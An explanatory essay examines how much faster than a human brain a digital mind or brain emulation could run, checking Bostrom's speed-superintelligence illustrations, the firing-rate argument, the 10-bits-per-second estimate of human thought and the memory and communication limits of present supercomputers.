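# Speeding Up a Digital Mind: Physical Limits, Subjective Time and the Pace of Research

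## What it means to speed up a mind

How fast a computer program runs depends on the machine running it, so if a mind could run as a program, it could run faster than a human brain. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence often illustrate this with a mind sped up a million times. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI risk researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calculate that a human mind at that speed would complete a year of thinking in 31 seconds of ordinary time, and a thousand years in eight and a half hours. They think it should be physically possible to build a brain this fast without shrinking it or rewriting its software. Bostrom used the same figure in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a mind completing a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

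The arithmetic needs a single number, the speed-up factor k, which states how many times faster than the original a mind runs. Physical time is what an ordinary clock outside the mind measures. Subjective time is the time the original, unaccelerated mind would need for the same thinking. The two are related by:

physical time = subjective time / k

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at k = 1,000,000 a subjective year takes 31.6 seconds. A subjective millennium takes 8.8 hours, slightly more than Bostrom and Yudkowsky's rounded figure. The table gives the same conversions for other factors, along with the subjective length of a one-metre fall, which takes 0.45 seconds of clock time.

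| Speed-up factor k | Physical time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one physical second | Subjective length of a one-metre fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 17 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 11.6 days | 5.2 days |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.03 seconds | 32 years | 14 years |

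Subjective time measures how much thinking a mind gets through. It does not refer to a person's impression of how quickly time is going, and whether a fast mind would also feel that a year had passed is a separate question. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a stimulant drug that makes thoughts race. They write that the drug probably does little to the speed of the brain's basic processes, and that the brain more likely jumps between more thoughts and spends less time on each. In a mind at k = 1,000, by contrast, every step takes a thousandth of the time.

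### Brains, processors and emulations

A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron signals by sending a spike, a brief electrical pulse, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to send its own. Each neuron has about 1,000 incoming connections, according to an engineer commenting on the forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, measured in hertz (Hz).

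A processor is made of transistors, which are very small electrical switches. Its clock sends out regular pulses that time the switching, and the clock rate is the number of pulses per second. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* includes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book that compares a neuron's peak firing rate of about 200 Hz with a processor's clock rate of about 2 billion Hz. Many of the large speed-up factors in this literature start from a comparison like this, although a neuron's spike and a clock pulse have quite different functions.

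Bostrom points out that because neurons are slow, anything a brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A processor can run billions of steps in sequence in a second, and Bostrom notes that many of the most useful algorithms in computer science are hard to split into parts that can run at the same time.

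An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking and behaviour. No one has made one of a human being. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who also use the word "uploading", describe how it might go:

1. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices under automated microscopes, finely enough to capture the neurons, their connections and whatever else matters to how the brain works.
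2. They combine the resulting map with a library of neuroscience that specifies how each type of neuron and synapse behaves.
3. They run the whole as a program, which then lives in a virtual environment or controls a robot body.

Speeding up an emulation means computing the same simulated brain activity in less time. Suppose the program advances the simulated brain in steps of one millisecond. If the computer takes one millisecond to calculate each step, the emulation runs at the same speed as the original brain, and the speedup factor k is 1. If a faster computer takes one microsecond per step, k is 1,000. Given the same inputs, the program passes through the same states in the same order on either computer.

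An AI system that wasn't copied from a brain has no original to compare its speed with. The natural alternative is to compare it with a person doing the same task, but then the speedup depends on the task. A pocket calculator does long division far faster than a person but can't write a letter at all. A claim that an AI "thinks a thousand times faster" is therefore incomplete unless the task is specified.

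### Bostrom's illustrations, checked

Bostrom calls a mind of this kind a speed superintelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *speed superintelligence* defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A system can meet this definition without any new abilities, and Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware.

His best-known illustrations, which Milan quotes at length in *On the potential of superfast minds*, mostly use a factor of 10,000. At that speed an emulation could read a book in a few seconds, since a book that takes ten hours to read would take 3.6 seconds. It could also write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon if the thesis needed only thought, because four hours would give it 40,000 subjective hours, or about four and a half years with nights and weekends included. If the thesis depended on growing cells in a dish,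 the emulation would still have to wait for them to grow.

The third illustration is a friend who drops a teacup. Bostrom has the fast mind watch it sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. The arithmetic is wrong, though the error does not damage Bostrom's point. An object falling from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to land, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall of one metre therefore takes 0.45 seconds, which is an hour and a quarter for a mind running 10,000 times faster. For the fall to last three hours, the friend would have to drop the cup from nearly six metres up.

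Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a less extreme example, in which an emulation sped up 1,000 times finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while a coffee mug falls. A one-metre fall would last seven and a half minutes for the emulation, which is enough time if it had already read most of the newspaper.

Both scenes also assume that the mind sees through a fast enough camera. An ordinary video camera takes about 30 pictures a second. At 10,000 times human speed, its pictures would arrive five and a half subjective minutes apart, and the whole fall would consist of 13 or 14 stills. To see smooth slow motion, the emulation would need a camera about 10,000 times faster.

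### Faster, more and better

Speed is one of three ways Bostrom thinks an intellect could exceed the human level. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares the three to the ways a baker might be better, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

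A long mathematical proof shows why the differences matter. Suppose a proof has a serial depth of 1,000, meaning it has 1,000 steps and none can begin until the one before it is finished. If each step takes a mathematician one day, she needs 1,000 days at ordinary speed and one day at k = 1,000. A thousand mathematicians at ordinary speed still need 1,000 days, because adding people doesn't reduce the serial depth, and on any given day 999 of them have nothing to do. In 1,000 days, either the group or the fast mathematician could finish a thousand separate proofs of this length, so their throughput (the total work done per day) is the same. But the group has a lower serial speed, the rate at which steps that must follow one another get done.

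Most work is a mixture. If S is the number of days of work that must happen in order, P the number of days that people can divide up freely, and N the number of minds, then, leaving aside the time they spend coordinating:

physical time = (S + P/N) / k

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 days of work could be divided among many people. A thousand ordinary mathematicians would then need 400.6 days, and the single fast one would still need one day.

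Writers on this subject often confuse the speed of a mind with the number of minds. In a lecture on the dangers of AI, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) remarked that raw speed "can always be ramped up with enough parallelism". He was discussing how a machine searches a large memory. His remark is true of that task, because a thousand searchers can each take a thousandth of the memory, but it is not true of the proof. A more recent example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to a review in The Spectator, a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month. That could describe either one mind at k = 12,000 or 12,000 minds at ordinary human speed, none of which would finish the 1,000-step proof any sooner than a human.

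The reading-group post argues that speed is the more powerful of the two. A group has to split a task into parts and spend time communicating, and it can never produce a single result as quickly as one fast mind, so a fast mind should be able to do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. The post considers the objection that people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, and replies that a single fast mind could take up different approaches at different times. That reply seems inadequate, because a mind with subjective centuries could study several fields but would bring the same habits and blind spots to all of them, and nobody else would be working fast enough to catch its mistakes.

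The post uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet. It suggests that a person running at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. The claim about ten people is plausible, but the claim about the faster person holds only if the web pages also load ten times faster.

Thinking better is also different from thinking faster. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whom Bostrom and Yudkowsky cite, used "weak superintelligence" for a mind that thinks like a human but much faster. He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. In the proof example, a better mathematician might see a ten-step route, or find a step that the original would have missed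 however long she looked.

One reply to Vinge is that quality of thought may be only speed, since a patient person with enough paper can in principle carry out by hand any computation a cleverer mind performs. But if one second of the cleverer mind's thinking took 10^15 basic operations (a figure assumed for the example), a person doing one operation per second would need 32 million years to reproduce it. Even at k = 1,000,000, the work would take 32 years of clock time, and the person could finish it without understanding the result.

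Bostrom argues that each of the three kinds could eventually produce the others. A fast mind, for example, could use its extra time to design a better mind. The three kinds still respond differently to added resources, so *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the returns on bigger brains, faster brains and larger populations as separate problems.

### Four questions to keep apart

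Arguments about fast minds tend to slide between four questions, and a good answer to one of them settles little about the rest.

Speeding up a mind appears to be a coherent idea for an emulation, since a program can pass through the same states in less time. It is much less clear that anyone can calculate the speedup by inferring a human "thinking rate" from the firing of neurons and dividing a chip's clock rate by it.

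Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that speeding up a mind by a factor of a million is physically possible, largely because signals in the brain travel so much more slowly than light. Whether a real machine could make use of that difference depends on signal delay, energy and heat.

A speed-up that is physically possible may still cost more than anyone would pay. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* sets out the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power, at about twice the cost, while the memory that stores its brain stays about the same size. On this reasoning, one mind at k = 1,000 needs about as much computing power as a thousand copies at k = 1, but the copies need a thousand times as much memory.

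In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, Bostrom (2009) calls human brain power arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilization develops. If so, faster brains should mean faster progress. A commenter on the reading-group post disagrees, and estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000 as the number of scientists grew. He blames the scientific community's limited capacity to notice and absorb new work, while others in the thread think earlier scientists took the easier discoveries. He does not set out his figures in the thread, and they concern the number of minds rather than their speed, so they are only indirect evidence about faster minds. But if attention is the bottleneck, it would also limit a fast mind whose readers are all slow.

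## Whether neuron firing rates set a human thinking rate

The best-known argument for very fast machine minds compares the firing rate of a neuron with the clock rate of a processor. Written out in steps, it goes:

1. A neuron sends at most about 200 spikes per second.
2. A processor's clock sends about 2 billion pulses per second.
3. The second number is ten million times the first.
4. A machine could therefore think ten million times faster than a person.

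The first two steps are roughly right and the third is a division, but the fourth does not follow. The figures are Bostrom's, and he doesn't draw that conclusion in the passage AI Impacts reproduces, but others do. Ege Erdil wrote *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* in January 2024 because he often met the idea that the speed gap between neurons and chips makes AIs think "many orders of magnitude faster" than humans.

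### The work in each step

How long a thought takes depends on its serial depth and on how long each step lasts:

thinking time = serial depth × time per step

A machine that thinks the same thought is therefore faster by a factor of:

k = (brain's serial depth × brain's time per step) / (machine's serial depth × machine's time per step)

Firing rates and clock rates are relevant only to the time per step. Deriving k = 10,000,000 from them requires assuming that the two serial depths are equal, so that a processor does in one clock pulse what a neuron does between spikes. But a neuron combines signals from about 1,000 incoming connections, while a simple processor might add two numbers per pulse.

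If simulating one step of a brain takes one addition per connection, a brain with 100 billion neurons and 1,000 connections per neuron needs 10^14 additions per step. A processor that does one addition per pulse, at 2 billion pulses per second, would take 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. If the brain takes 5 milliseconds for the same step (the gap between spikes at 200 Hz), the processor is ten million times slower.

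A second machine could have the same 2 GHz clock but a separate adding circuit for every connection. The circuits would add each neuron's 1,000 inputs in pairs, then add the 500 sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Ten rounds take ten clock pulses, or 5 billionths of a second, so this machine would run a million times faster than the brain.

An engineer who commented on Erdil's post spelled out an assumption of this kind. He imagined a chip design with a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in a network, put the brain's rate at 1,000 to 2,000 steps per second, and estimated a speed-up of one to two million times. He calculated that, for a network of 175 billion connections, the design would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, a leading AI chip at the time. His speed-up estimate may be too high or too low, but it is based on a particular machine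 design, and the clock rate is only one part of that design.

Erdil objects that a graphics processor's clock period, about a billionth of a second, is far shorter than the time the chip takes to do any useful computation. One reader replied that the interval between two spikes of a neuron is likewise far shorter than the time a useful thought takes. Erdil agreed, and said that this was a reason not to use either number.

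A second gap in the argument is that a neuron's firing rate measures how often it signals, not how quickly it responds to incoming signals. A neuron that averages two spikes per second does not need half a second to pass a signal on. A chain of such neurons, each firing once, could carry a signal through dozens of steps in well under a second.

### Several rates for one brain

Neuroscience offers several other numbers that could serve as the brain's "rate". *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that an average neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, sends only a few spikes per second. Strong stimulation can drive the cells that carry the eye's output to an average of about 50 spikes per second. Individual spikes are timed much more precisely than these rates suggest. A single optic nerve fibre can mark the arrival of the feature it responds to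 with a precision of one millisecond, which is also roughly how long a spike lasts. At the engineer's rate of 1,000 steps per second, each step also lasts one millisecond.

Whole actions are much slower than the firing of a single neuron. The engineer assumes that a person needs 300 milliseconds to respond to an event, including about 100 milliseconds for the signal to reach a limb.

Psychologists also time people as they choose between several possible responses. Zheng and Meister estimate that people process about 5 bits per second in these tasks, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. According to *Interactive Inference* (2025), researchers model the time such a task takes by multiplying the information in it by a constant, the time per bit. At 5 bits per second the constant is 0.2 seconds, so a choice among eight equally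 likely options, or three bits, would take 0.6 seconds.

| Candidate rate | Approximate value | What it measures | 2 GHz divided by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate in the cortex | 3 per second | How often a typical neuron sends a spike | 700 million |
| Reactions | 3 per second | The whole path from eye to moving limb | 600 million |
| Two-way choices | 5 per second | Information used in choosing a response | 400 million |
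| Peak firing rate | 200 per second | The most spikes a neuron sends in a second | 10 million |
| Spike timing | 1,000 per second | The finest timing in a neuron's signal | 2 million |

The results in the last column differ by a factor of 350. Someone could get a large number by picking the average firing rate, or a small one by picking the timing of spikes. However, a neuron that seldom fires is not necessarily slow. Each rate describes a real process, but neuroscience gives no reason to treat any one of them as the speed of thought.

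### The hundred-step argument

Bostrom's claim that a brain can fit only about a hundred steps into a second is a better argument from the slowness of neurons, because it concerns serial depth, the number of steps that happen one after another. If a neuron needs around 10 milliseconds to gather its inputs and affect the next neuron, a signal can pass through about a hundred neurons in a second. People can recognise a face or understand a short sentence in that time, so the brain cannot be recognising faces through a long series of small operations done one at a time.

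The limit depends on how long a step is assumed to take. The engineer who commented on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* started from a reaction time of 300 milliseconds, subtracted the time signals take to travel from the eye and to the limb, and allowed one millisecond for each layer of neurons in between. He calculated that 187 layers would fit, though his own figures give 197. At that pace, 1,000 steps would fit in a second, ten times Bostrom's number. Bostrom's number seems more realistic for neurons that have to collect many inputs before they fire, but both are upper limits.

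A machine that copies the brain's own steps could complete one second of human thought in about a hundred steps, however many operations it had to run in parallel within each step. If each step took one microsecond, the thought would take a tenth of a millisecond, and k would be 10,000. But a machine that needed a tenth of a second per step would take ten seconds, making it slower than the person. The hundred-step argument therefore limits the number of steps but not how long each one takes.

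It also applies only to short acts. An hour of work on a proof has room for 360,000 steps at the same pace, and a machine using a different method might need far more or far fewer. Bostrom expects that many tasks would be done much more efficiently if the brain's ability to match patterns in parallel were combined with fast serial processing. A mind with both would probably not follow the human sequence of steps, in which case the brain's serial depth would no longer be a guide to the machine's.

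### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimated the speed of thought from existing measurements of how fast people perform tasks. Neith explains in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that they searched for these measurements in published studies, popular science articles and Guinness World Records. Zheng and Meister concluded that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second.

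The method is to count the different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. If there are n equally likely possibilities, picking one conveys log₂ n bits. A skilled typist, for example, produces 120 words per minute, or about 10 keystrokes per second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The force of each keystroke doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. Zheng and Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which corresponds to about 10 bits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

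| Activity | Measurement | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Tetris, top rank | Converted from play | 7 |
| StarCraft, professional | Converted from play | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 characters per second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to an English talk | 160 words per minute | 13 |
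| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

The Rubik's cube is a test of whether slow fingers hold people back. In the blindfolded event, the contestant first studies the cube and then solves it without looking, so looking and moving take place separately. In the record-setting solve that Zheng and Meister use, the two took 5.5 and about 7.3 seconds. If the fingers were the main obstacle, inspection should have taken a much smaller share of the time. (The paper prints the number of arrangements of the cube as 4.3 × 10^16. The correct number is 4.3 × 10^19, and the 65 bits in the calculation match the correct one.)

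The figure of 10 bits per second is rounded. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the measured range as about 5 to 20 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister's list includes reading at 28 to 45, speech in 17 languages at 39 and object recognition at 30 to 50. All of these rates are far below the rate at which the senses take in information. One cone cell, a light detector in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister call the ratio of sensory input to behaviour the "sifting number", put it at about 100 million, and say it remains largely unexplained.

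Their comparison with single neurons matters most for the firing-rate argument. A spike conveys about 2 bits, so a cortical neuron that fires a few times per second transmits around 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does. They found a similar mismatch in flies. A tethered fly's turning response to a moving scene carried 0.62 bits per second, a hundredth of what a single neuron in the fly's visual system conveys about the same kind of movement. If neuron firing rates set the rate of behaviour, a brain with billions of neurons should transmit far more information than a single neuron does.

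Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to people following only one train of thought at a time. A person who faces two tasks at once has to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A shortage of neurons can't easily explain this, because one realistic simulation of a simple decision needed only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Nobody has yet identified what keeps the brain from running many of them on separate problems. Human behaviour seems to be slow at least largely because of how the brain is organised, and an emulation would copy that organisation. At k = 1,000, it would act at about 10,000 bits per second but still follow one train of thought.

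Dividing a machine's data rate by 10 bits per second, though, would not show how many times faster than a human it thinks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the quantity as the uncertainty about the outcome of a task that a person can remove each second, which measures results and leaves out the work behind them. A chess player who considers 32 possible moves for ten minutes and then plays one has produced 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but she has not been thinking a thousand times more slowly than a typist. A home Wi-Fi network does no thinking, yet it can carry 100 million bits per second, ten million times the human figure.

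Critics have mostly asked what the estimate leaves out. In *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information flow* (2025), Case Western Reserve University reports that Sauerbrei, one of its neuroscientists, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Meister accepts that the study covers mostly conscious processing, but he told Neith he knows of no case in which someone demonstrably learned or responded much faster without awareness.

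Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and has a commercial interest in the question, estimated the information rate of bodily control. It assumed 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions sampled 10 times per second, which gives about 465 bits per second. This calculation treats every posture as equally likely at every moment. In walking, the joints move together in a pattern that repeats with each stride, so the true rate must be much lower, though it could still exceed 10 bits per second.

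Colin Camerer, an economist at Caltech, suggested a different possibility to Neith, that experiments do a poor job of showing what the decision-making parts of the brain can do. He would like to see studies of harder tasks at which people become extraordinarily good. His doubt seems justified, because nearly everything on Zheng and Meister's list tests quick performance, and none of it measures how fast a person makes progress on a problem that takes a week.

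### A thousand transistor operations per spike

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a more careful version of the argument from firing rates. Transistors switch billions of times per second, they write, while unusually fast neurons spike only a hundred times. Even if the work of one spike took 1,000 transistor operations, human-quality thinking could run 10,000 times faster on a machine. With a billion switches per second the calculation is:

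1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

They explain the figure of 1,000 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website. They imagine that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron and must flip 1,000 times in series for every spike, perhaps because the spike's strength depends on 999 different interactions along its path. They consider this a very generous allowance, but it covers only the information a spike passes on, and they are not predicting what a full biological simulation of a neuron would need. Determining whether the neuron spikes in the first place takes extra computation. They know of no scientific consensus on how much, but would be surprised if it required well over a thousand flips in series.

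If each spike required a thousand more flips, the factor would fall from 10,000 to 5,000, so the omission matters less than it might seem. The advantage would vanish only if each spike took 10 million flips in series. But the factor of 10,000 depends on a number that Yudkowsky and Soares chose as an illustration. Allowing 100 flips per spike would have given a factor of 100,000, and allowing 100,000 would have given 100.

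The passage provoked a dispute online. One critic called it an "egregious error" and another called it "utterly false". Max Harms, puzzled by the strength of the reaction, quoted both in a post on the forum LessWrong and asked someone to explain the problem. The second critic replied that he did expect AIs to run quite a bit faster than people, but that this did not follow from the speed of transistors.

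He later withdrew the complaint and called the book's argument "directionally correct", persuaded by a commenter called Max H (not Harms). Max H conceded that neither clock speed nor firing rate translates directly into speed of thought, but argued that both are good indicators of power density, the power a device uses per unit of volume. He estimated that silicon chips have about 10,000 times the brain's power density. In his view, biology has kept the brain running very slowly, while engineers have pushed chips close to their physical limits, so a machine that can run the brain's methods at all should have a great deal of room to run them faster.

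His retraction concerned the direction of the argument and gives little support to the figure of 10,000. The book's estimate relies on an assumed 1,000 operations per spike, though Max H thought its agreement with his own was no coincidence. An earlier comment under Erdil's post gives power densities of about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre for a desktop processor and 0.01 for a brain, a ratio of 100,000. Power density is also an uncertain guide to speed, since a chip may use more power because it works faster or because it needs more energy to do the same work.

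Another participant thought the critic had been wrong to retract. He argued that transistor operations are so small that a spike must be equivalent to well over 1,000 of them, and he would not rule out billions. Harms replied that the total didn't matter much, since a machine can do many operations at once, and that the question was how many had to happen in series. Max H gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. It contains about 5,000 logic gates, with about four transistors in each, but it can deliver its answer in around eight clock pulses. A spike's work could therefore involve a huge number of transistor operations and still take fewer than 1,000 pulses. The participant then acknowledged that he might have misread the passage.

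Harms and Max H seem to be right about this. Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* gives estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 arithmetic operations per second. That uncertainty greatly affects how much hardware an emulation would need, but it has much less effect on the emulation's maximum speed, provided the extra operations can run in parallel. A stronger objection to the 10,000-fold claim would be that a neuron's behaviour has great serial depth, meaning that many steps must run one after another. Nobody in the thread offered evidence for this or showed that the depth is below 1,000, although Hanson has tried to count the circuit cycles that would stand in for a neuron.

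### What the 200 Hz figure supports

Neurons take milliseconds to act, while electronic switches take less than a billionth of a second. A machine with enough circuits working in parallel could therefore go through the brain's sequence of steps faster than the brain does, provided that a neuron's work doesn't break down into millions of steps in series. The writer Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster*, observes that no law of nature makes human thought a speed limit or requires a human-level AI to think one human-second per second. The slowness of neurons is good evidence for that view, but it doesn't show whether a machine that someone builds would be ten times faster than a brain, a million times faster, or slower.

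An emulation's speed-up doesn't depend on a human thinking rate, because k measures the emulation's speed relative only to its own original, whether the neurons fire twice a second or 200 times. Emulations of a quick-witted person and a slow one could both run at k = 10, and the first would still think faster than the second.

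## Running a simulated brain faster than real time

An emulation can run faster than the original brain only if thinking has no built-in pace. Those who believe it has none argue that thinking is a computation, and that a computation fixes the order of its steps but not how long each one takes. For example, two clerks who add up the same column of figures at different speeds write down the same subtotals in the same order.

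### The pace of a simulated neuron

A single simulated neuron is enough to show how this works. *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020) uses one of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage rises as input arrives, leaks back towards a resting level, and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. A basic program for such a neuron calculates the voltage once per step:

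new voltage = old voltage + (Δt / τ) × (resting voltage − old voltage + input)

Here Δt is the biological time one step covers, meaning the time the living neuron would take, and τ is the time constant, which determines how quickly the voltage leaks away. Both are numbers inside the program, and the time the computer takes to calculate a step is not in the equation.

Suppose the resting voltage is −65 millivolts, the threshold is −50, the input is 20, τ is 10 milliseconds and Δt is 1 millisecond. Starting from rest, the voltage is −63 after one step and −61.2 after two, and it crosses the threshold on step 14, producing a spike. The speed of the computer changes only how long those steps take to run. The spike comes after 14 milliseconds at one millisecond per step, after 7 milliseconds at half a millisecond per step, and after 14 microseconds at one microsecond per step.

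Lengthening Δt would also make the program finish sooner, but it would change the result. With Δt at 5 milliseconds, the voltage reaches the threshold on the second step, so the neuron fires after 10 milliseconds of biological time instead of 14.

The argument holds for a whole brain only if every internal process speeds up by the same factor. Suppose a synapse grows stronger when the neurons it connects fire within 20 milliseconds of each other. If the program timed that window by an ordinary clock at k = 1,000, the window would last 20 subjective seconds, and the emulation would learn connections between unrelated events. A hormone that normally fades in an hour would, if timed by the same clock, linger for six subjective weeks. The sleep cycle must speed up too, because sixteen subjective waking hours pass in 58 seconds. An emulation that could sleep only once per calendar day would stay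 awake for almost two subjective years at a stretch.

A program can avoid these errors by timing everything in simulation steps, but its inputs must then arrive on the same schedule. If a microphone fed sound at the ordinary rate to an emulation running 1,000 times faster than real time, a 440 Hz note would reach it at 0.44 cycles per subjective second, far too low for a human to hear.

### Keeping up with the world

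In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) argues that speed is essential to intelligence. A creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex its brain. He imagines two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower and built from beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world, and Dennett thinks this might be reason enough to say that only it has a mind.

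Dennett's requirement is about relative speed, so it is compatible with the idea that pace itself makes no difference. If the events that mattered unfolded a hundred times more slowly, he writes, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. He denies that some critical speed produces a mysterious new effect. His argument therefore allows a mind to run at any pace, provided that it can still deal with its surroundings. That condition is much harder for slow minds to meet than for fast ones. A mind at k = 0.001 cannot catch a ball, whereas a mind at k = 1,000 has plenty of time to decide where to put its hand and then has to wait for the hand to move.

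*Fast Thinking* is a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who denies that running a program is ever enough to have a mind. But Searle concedes that a device made of silicon chips might reproduce, in real time, everything a brain does in response to its inputs. The disagreement is therefore about whether such a device would have a mind (see "Whether a faster mind has more experience"), and the argument about pace applies to the device's behaviour either way.

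Dennett was less sure than Searle that anyone could build the device. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had estimated the brain's processing rate at 10^15 operations per second, about 100,000 times the rate of the parallel computers of the 1980s. Dennett thought the true requirement might be higher. If each neuron used its own molecules to compute, a chip simulating those molecules would be larger and slower than the molecules themselves, and the simulation might never reach k = 1. Rodolfo Llinás, another neuroscientist, told him that a neuron has no quick way to turn the state of a molecule into a spike, so the slow spread of the signal through the cell would cancel out any time the molecules had saved. Dennett conceded that his argument was inconclusive and probably hopeless.

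Computers have since passed Sejnowski's figure. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a network with as many neurons as a human brain on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, at 2.4 × 10^16 arithmetic operations per second, 24 times what Sejnowski thought a brain needed. But arithmetic rate is a poor guide to how fast a simulated brain can run, because moving data usually takes longer than calculating with it.

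### One step of the simulation

In each step, a computer simulating a brain has four jobs:

1. It updates the neurons. Each processor calculates new voltages for the neurons it holds and notes which of them have fired.
2. It delivers the spikes. For each neuron that fired, the program looks up the outgoing synapses and adds the strength of each one to the input of the neuron on the other side. Since a spike takes time to travel along an axon, the program stores it until the step when it is due.
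3. It changes the synapses. Learning alters their strengths, so the program must write to its record of the connections as well as read from it.
4. It synchronises. A processor cannot safely begin a step until it has received every spike due in that step, so fast processors wait for slow ones.

The computer must complete each step in Δt / k of real time, where Δt is the simulated time per step and k is the speedup. With steps of 1 millisecond and k = 1,000,000, it has one nanosecond per step, or about two cycles of a 2 GHz clock. LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds to carry a message over a single hop, about a thousand times longer.

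The amount of data is just as much of a problem. If a brain has 10^14 synapses and each is active about once a second, it produces about 10^14 synaptic events per second of biological time. At k = 1,000,000, the computer must process about 10^20 events per second of physical time.

For each event, the computer does about one addition, but it must first fetch a record of the synapse. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-byte record, with four bytes for the strength, one for the delay and two for the target neuron. The 18,432 LineShine nodes that Feng and colleagues used can do at most 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second and can read about 1.5 × 10^17 bytes per second from their fastest memory. Delivering spikes at k = 1,000,000 would therefore require 45 times as much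 arithmetic as the nodes can do and 4,700 times as much memory traffic as they can handle. On these figures, memory traffic alone would limit an emulation on LineShine to about k = 200.

Even that assumes the processors could read the synapses in an orderly sequence. But a neuron's targets are scattered across the brain, and so across the computer's memory, and only a few neurons fire in any one step. Messages between processors are also small, averaging 357 bytes in Feng and colleagues' simulation, while network links usually need packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. Sent one at a time, such messages would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity, so the program bundles messages that are going the same way. Because signals travel slowly in the brain, a spike in this network isn't due for an average of 76 steps, and the program can send it while the processors do other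 work. These measures made the whole simulation 59 to 262 per cent faster than with standard communication software.

### Why adding processors stops helping

Schöfmann and colleagues address the memory problem with IPUs, machine-learning chips made by Graphcore in which each processor core has its own fast memory beside it. They simulated the cortical microcircuit, a standard benchmark that models the tissue under one square millimetre of the cortex's surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. On four chips it ran 22.7 times faster than real time, the record for this network. In each simulation step, delivering the spikes took the most time and updating the neurons took the least.

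Doubling the number of chips to eight slowed the simulation to at most 15.6 times real time. Extra processors shorten only the work that can be divided among them. They don't reduce the time spent exchanging spikes and waiting, and can increase it because the spikes have to reach more places. The microcircuit needs so little calculation that communication and waiting already take up most of the running time with four chips.

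Waiting takes a lot of time because the work is uneven. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that, in their fastest arrangement, a thread (one of six streams of work on a core) handles an average of 2.7 active synapses per step. The busiest thread handles about 18, and all the others must wait for it.

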